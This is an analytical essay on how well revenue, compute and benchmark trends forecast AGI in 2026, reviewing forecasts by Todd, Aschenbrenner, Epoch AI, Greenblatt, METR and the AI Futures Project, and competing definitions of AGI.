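Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark and the hardest to game, because customers don't have to care about benchmark scores. In the spring of 2026, he calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold.

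Revenue on this scale is strong evidence that the products are useful. Businesses can compare an AI system with the alternatives, including cheap open-weight models, and they have little reason to keep paying for one that only does well on tests. Todd argues that competition is more likely to keep prices below the products' value to customers than above it.

Revenue is much weaker evidence of how general the products are. A company can earn a lot from one kind of work, such as programming, and a slight gain in reliability can suddenly make a product worth buying for a task on which the old version failed too often. Either would make revenue grow much faster than ability. Pocket calculators beat people at arithmetic in the 1960s and sold well, as The Indian Express points out in a similar comparison, but they did not replace accountants.

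Shifts in market share also affect the revenue trend. By Todd's figures, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, which would have happened even if neither company's growth rate had increased. Anthropic's growth was also limited by the computing capacity it could get, so revenue partly measures the supply of chips.

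Falling prices can reduce revenue even as capability improves. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional projects, at less than a third of the cost. A customer who used it for the same amount of such work would pay less for a better product. Revenue rises only if lower costs lead customers to use AI more, so revenue growth reflects demand as much as intelligence.

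Usage can also lag behind capability. Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that people are wrong to read benchmark gains as a sign that agents will soon take their jobs, because real-world use also depends on other factors. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* (Faster, Please!) questioned whether businesses were keeping up with the models. Neither slow adoption nor fast revenue growth would therefore be good evidence of how far away AGI is.

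Revenue would be better evidence of generality if companies published it by type of work, along with how much human supervision each type needed. Growth across many occupations, with people checking less of the output, would be hard to explain without broad improvement. Total revenue doesn't show whether growth is that broad or comes from a boom in programming tools. It still matters to the timeline argument because it pays for chips, and without it developers could not keep increasing compute for long.

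## Forecasts based on compute and how they have turned out

Forecasters have combined growth in compute with trends in revenue and benchmark scores to make dated predictions, although revenue and scores can't directly show how far away AGI is. Several of these predictions can now be checked. A correct prediction supports the timeline argument only if it came true for the reasons the forecaster gave. For example, a prediction that larger training runs would produce better models is weaker support if the models improved mainly through RL.

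### Aschenbrenner's projection to 2027

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that training compute would grow by two to three orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. Given Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that means a training run of 2 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude Mythos Preview took 10^27. With a year left in the forecast period, a run within Aschenbrenner's range looks likely.

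Aschenbrenner's reasoning about what such runs would achieve has held up less well. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is under five times GPT-4's compute, or at most 0.7 orders of magnitude more. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, three years of better methods added three orders of magnitude. The total of nearly four is within the three to six that Aschenbrenner expected. If efficiency grew only threefold a year, the total is about two, below that range. Either way, better methods contributed far more to these models than larger runs did, whereas Aschenbrenner expected compute to contribute at least as much as algorithms.

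It is too early to judge his main prediction, that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by the end of 2027. His comparison of the models to experts with PhDs already fits their work on math and physics problems whose solutions can be checked, but not how they choose research questions.

### GPT-6's training run

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that scaling RL further would require larger runs and that OpenAI was about to get many new chips, including those at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

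GPT-6 Astra came out a year later. OpenAI has not published a FLOP figure for it, but PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run took place in Abilene and lasted 90 to 120 days. Each of these Nvidia Blackwell chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At a third of that speed, 100,000 of them would perform 6 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP over the run, compared with 1 to 4 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5.

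The length of the run is the least certain of these numbers, but Epoch AI's prediction would hold even if the run were much shorter, so it was probably right. A Blackwell chip does about as much computation as 2.5 H100s. The top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 is 100,000 H100s running for 165 days, which 100,000 Blackwell chips could match in 66 days. They could match the bottom of the range in about two weeks.

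It was also right about the chips, if OpenAI did train Astra at Abilene. The argument about RL is harder to check because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets" on pretraining, RL and alignment but doesn't say how the company divided the compute. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026, so some of the extra compute probably went into pretraining, a possibility Epoch AI had also allowed for.

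GPT-6 Astra's capability was in line with the existing trend, despite its larger training run. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an ECI score of 166, up from 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. Extending GPT-5's score at 15 points a year, roughly the pace since 2024, also gives 166. If Astra's run was 10 to 15 times the size of GPT-5's, the trend within Meta's model families implies that 7 to 10 of the 16 points came from compute, though this estimate is very rough because GPT-5's compute is uncertain. Still, a forecast based only on the release date would have been at least as accurate as one based on the size of the run.

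### Predictions that progress would stall

AI progress as a whole continued after late 2024 and early 2025, when doubts about pretraining led many observers to expect it to stall. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, 29 points above GPT-4.5, which came out 19 months earlier.

The sceptics were partly right, since OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed until 2026. But those who forecast a general stall wrongly assumed that there could be no large gains without large gains from pretraining. Gary Marcus's narrower claim, that pure scaling would not be enough, fits 2025 fairly well but 2026 less well, because OpenAI's loss then fell quickly. Tmychow's prediction that the laboratories' preference for small models was temporary has held up better than either.

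A later group of forecasts expected RL to run out of room. *METR Time Horizons*, published early in 2026, sketches a scenario in which the doubling time returns from 3.5 months to its old value of seven by the end of the year. Even then, two years of fast growth would leave time horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been:

2^(24/3.5) / 2^(24/7) ≈ 11

At the old pace, that gain would have taken two extra years. According to the post, developers got it without increasing compute any faster than before, which suggests capability depends less on compute than many people had thought.

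No slowdown had appeared by November, but the forecast also allowed for one in 2027, so it could still come true. The post's premise about RL remains sound, but RL was not the only source of progress. Pretraining began improving quickly again, and AI systems started to speed up research, which the post had mentioned as a way its forecast could fail.

The forecasts of a stall and of a slowdown both assumed that when one method of improvement weakened, nothing would replace it in time. That assumption has failed twice in two years, but another replacement may not arrive when the current methods weaken.

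### Greenblatt and the speed-up from AI

Greenblatt expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to thezvi. In April, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up at 1.15 to 1.2 times, even though engineers were working 1.6 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, and research also needs compute for experiments.

Greenblatt set out the calculation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

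speed of research = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

overall speed-up = 2/3 × speed of research + 1/3

Experiment compute here is relative to what the laboratory would have had anyway, so it equals 1 if AI only makes the staff faster. The final third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't change. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's staff were working 1.55 times as fast overall, which makes research 1.27 times as fast and progress 1.18 times as fast.

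METR's inspection of Anthropic in the autumn suggested a much larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. By Greenblatt's formula, a speed-up of that size would require staff to work about 3.7 times as fast, more than double his April guess.

Greenblatt's forecast was therefore probably too low, but the evidence isn't conclusive. METR said it would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that rise, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. His estimate could also have been right in April and out of date by October. Even if the forecast was wrong, the formula may be right, since most of the error could come from the estimate of how much AI was helping the staff.

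Before METR's inspection, Greenblatt had written that if he came to believe Anthropic's staff really were working four times as fast, his median forecast for AI that could take over software engineering would drop from four years away to about 1.3. He explained that most of this change would come from learning that models were already closer to the milestone than he had thought, which can't be learned from the trend line alone, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards.

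Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress in 2026. Ajeya Cotra published predictions on 14 January, and within about a month, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) called those for software engineering much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how Greenblatt shortened his timelines that spring after two coding models significantly exceeded his expectations. He then predicted that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's figure of 27 hours doesn't settle whether he was right, because METR's tasks are not limited to that kind of work.

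Greenblatt's doubts about a more aggressive forecast have held up better so far. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt argued that this was unlikely. With only months left, Anthropic still reports pervasive failures of judgment in its best models.

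METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports an August 2025 survey that asked whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight specialists in AI forecasting gave this threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%, and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records on general questions, gave it 8%. Both groups thought a marked acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and expected any speed-up to come mainly from post-training. This agrees with METR's later finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. The forecast remains open because that acceleration was only twofold and occurred at one company, while the forecast concerns the whole frontier.

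### How the AI Futures model turns compute into a date

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In December 2025, it released a model that simulates how training compute, experiment compute, human researchers and help from AI increase effective compute. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

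Compute determines how fast the simulated world approaches the milestone, but the modellers also have to decide how much effective compute the milestone requires. They first based this on METR's time horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, initially assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. In April 2026, he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, his estimate at the time, a threefold cut brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update, so perhaps a third of the change came from lowering the threshold.

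By August, the group was less satisfied with time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group's preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In a simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

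months remaining = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift and U is the uplift at which the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and a doubling time of five months, which put the milestone 21 months away. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these numbers. The alternative values are discussed in the same update, except for U = 10, which is only an illustration.

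| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Threshold of 32, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months, from Anthropic surveys | 15 | November 2027 |

This formula leaves out compute, but the full model includes it by letting growth in chips and researchers change the pace. The group can therefore estimate the effect of a slowdown in data centres or a limit on training. Uplift has a more natural threshold than time horizon, but its present value is hard to measure. Kokotajlo considered anything from 1.04 upwards possible, and much of the evidence for higher values came from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

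The group also used revenue as a check. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so a forecaster can extend that relation to the revenue an Automated Coder would bring, though that figure is also a guess. Kokotajlo was encouraged that uplift, time horizons and revenue gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is some evidence for that date, but he chose the thresholds for all three himself, and the group acknowledged that existing views might have subconsciously influenced its choices.

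The modellers also assume a straight-line relationship between the ECI and the logarithm of effective compute. They set the line's position and slope to match the current score, 161 in August, and the current growth of 15 points a year, so the match with today's trend isn't evidence for the assumption. They themselves call the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

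| Step towards a date | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Growth in chips and training runs | Measured trends and spending plans |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Disputed estimates, and assumptions about how far research depends on compute |
| From effective compute to the ECI | A straight line fitted to the current pace |
| From the ECI to an Automated Coder | Judgment about the threshold, informed by uplift, time horizons and revenue |
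| From an Automated Coder to AGI | A simulation of automated research, with judgments about AI's skill at choosing experiments |

### The revision after METR's report

METR's report on Anthropic revealed a large error in the forecasting model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The group had released that forecast less than three months earlier.

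The group then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. When the group ran its old model and kept only the simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7 times, the median arrival date was February 2027.

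That last date deserves the least weight because it comes from a small and unusual part of a model that had just made a bad prediction, for reasons the group had not yet worked out. The other estimates also rely on METR's finding, which is uncertain. Even so, every member of the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030.

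The group's grading of *AI 2027* changed just as quickly. In August, it judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with the speed-up from AI far behind most other measures. In November, it put that speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. The world's supply of chips had changed very little between the two assessments, but the group had new evidence about how useful existing models were inside one company.

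thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if development continues unchecked.

### Finding AGI on a capability scale

The ECI doesn't establish which score corresponds to AGI, so a forecast based on it depends on the threshold chosen. If the ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year from GPT-6 Astra's 166, it will reach 180 in about 11 months, 200 in a little over two years, and 250 in more than five and a half years. Doubling the pace would halve these times, but moving the threshold from 180 to 250 makes the wait six times as long.

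*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three possibilities must be true: AI saturates the benchmarks without reaching AGI, the fast pace of progress ends in 2026 or 2027, or AGI arrives in the late 2020s. Progress has not slowed yet. Saturation has begun, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while agents still do poorly at open-ended research. AGI in the late 2020s also remains possible. Better data on compute would help assess the second possibility but would not distinguish between the other two.

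The threshold in the post already looks doubtful. The post guessed that AI would double the speed of a company's research once models had time horizons of about six months, which it expected in early 2028. METR found roughly that effect at Anthropic in October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of 27 hours. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, nearly 40 times as long. Anthropic's internal models are stronger than its public ones, which explains part of the gap. But a forecaster could have predicted the growth of time horizons perfectly and still expected the effect on research more than a year too late.

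People disagree about the threshold for AGI even when they are judging a finished model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to GPT-6 Astra by declaring that AGI had arrived, though his company sells AI chips and has a financial interest in the claim. Brockman told an interviewer that most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate work with many steps. That score makes it hard to argue that Astra meets the charter's definition, although a benchmark score doesn't measure the share of work a model can do.

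Prominent forecasters' current estimates also use different milestones. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. Digg reported in November that his co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
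| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI, able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Hassabis and Legg do not necessarily disagree, because a system could match a typical person's abilities long before it matched the best human work in every field. Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few people could pass that test, and no one knows what ECI score or METR time horizon a system would need to pass it. A forecaster who adopts it as the standard for AGI can use compute trends to estimate how quickly models are improving, but has to guess how much more they need to improve.
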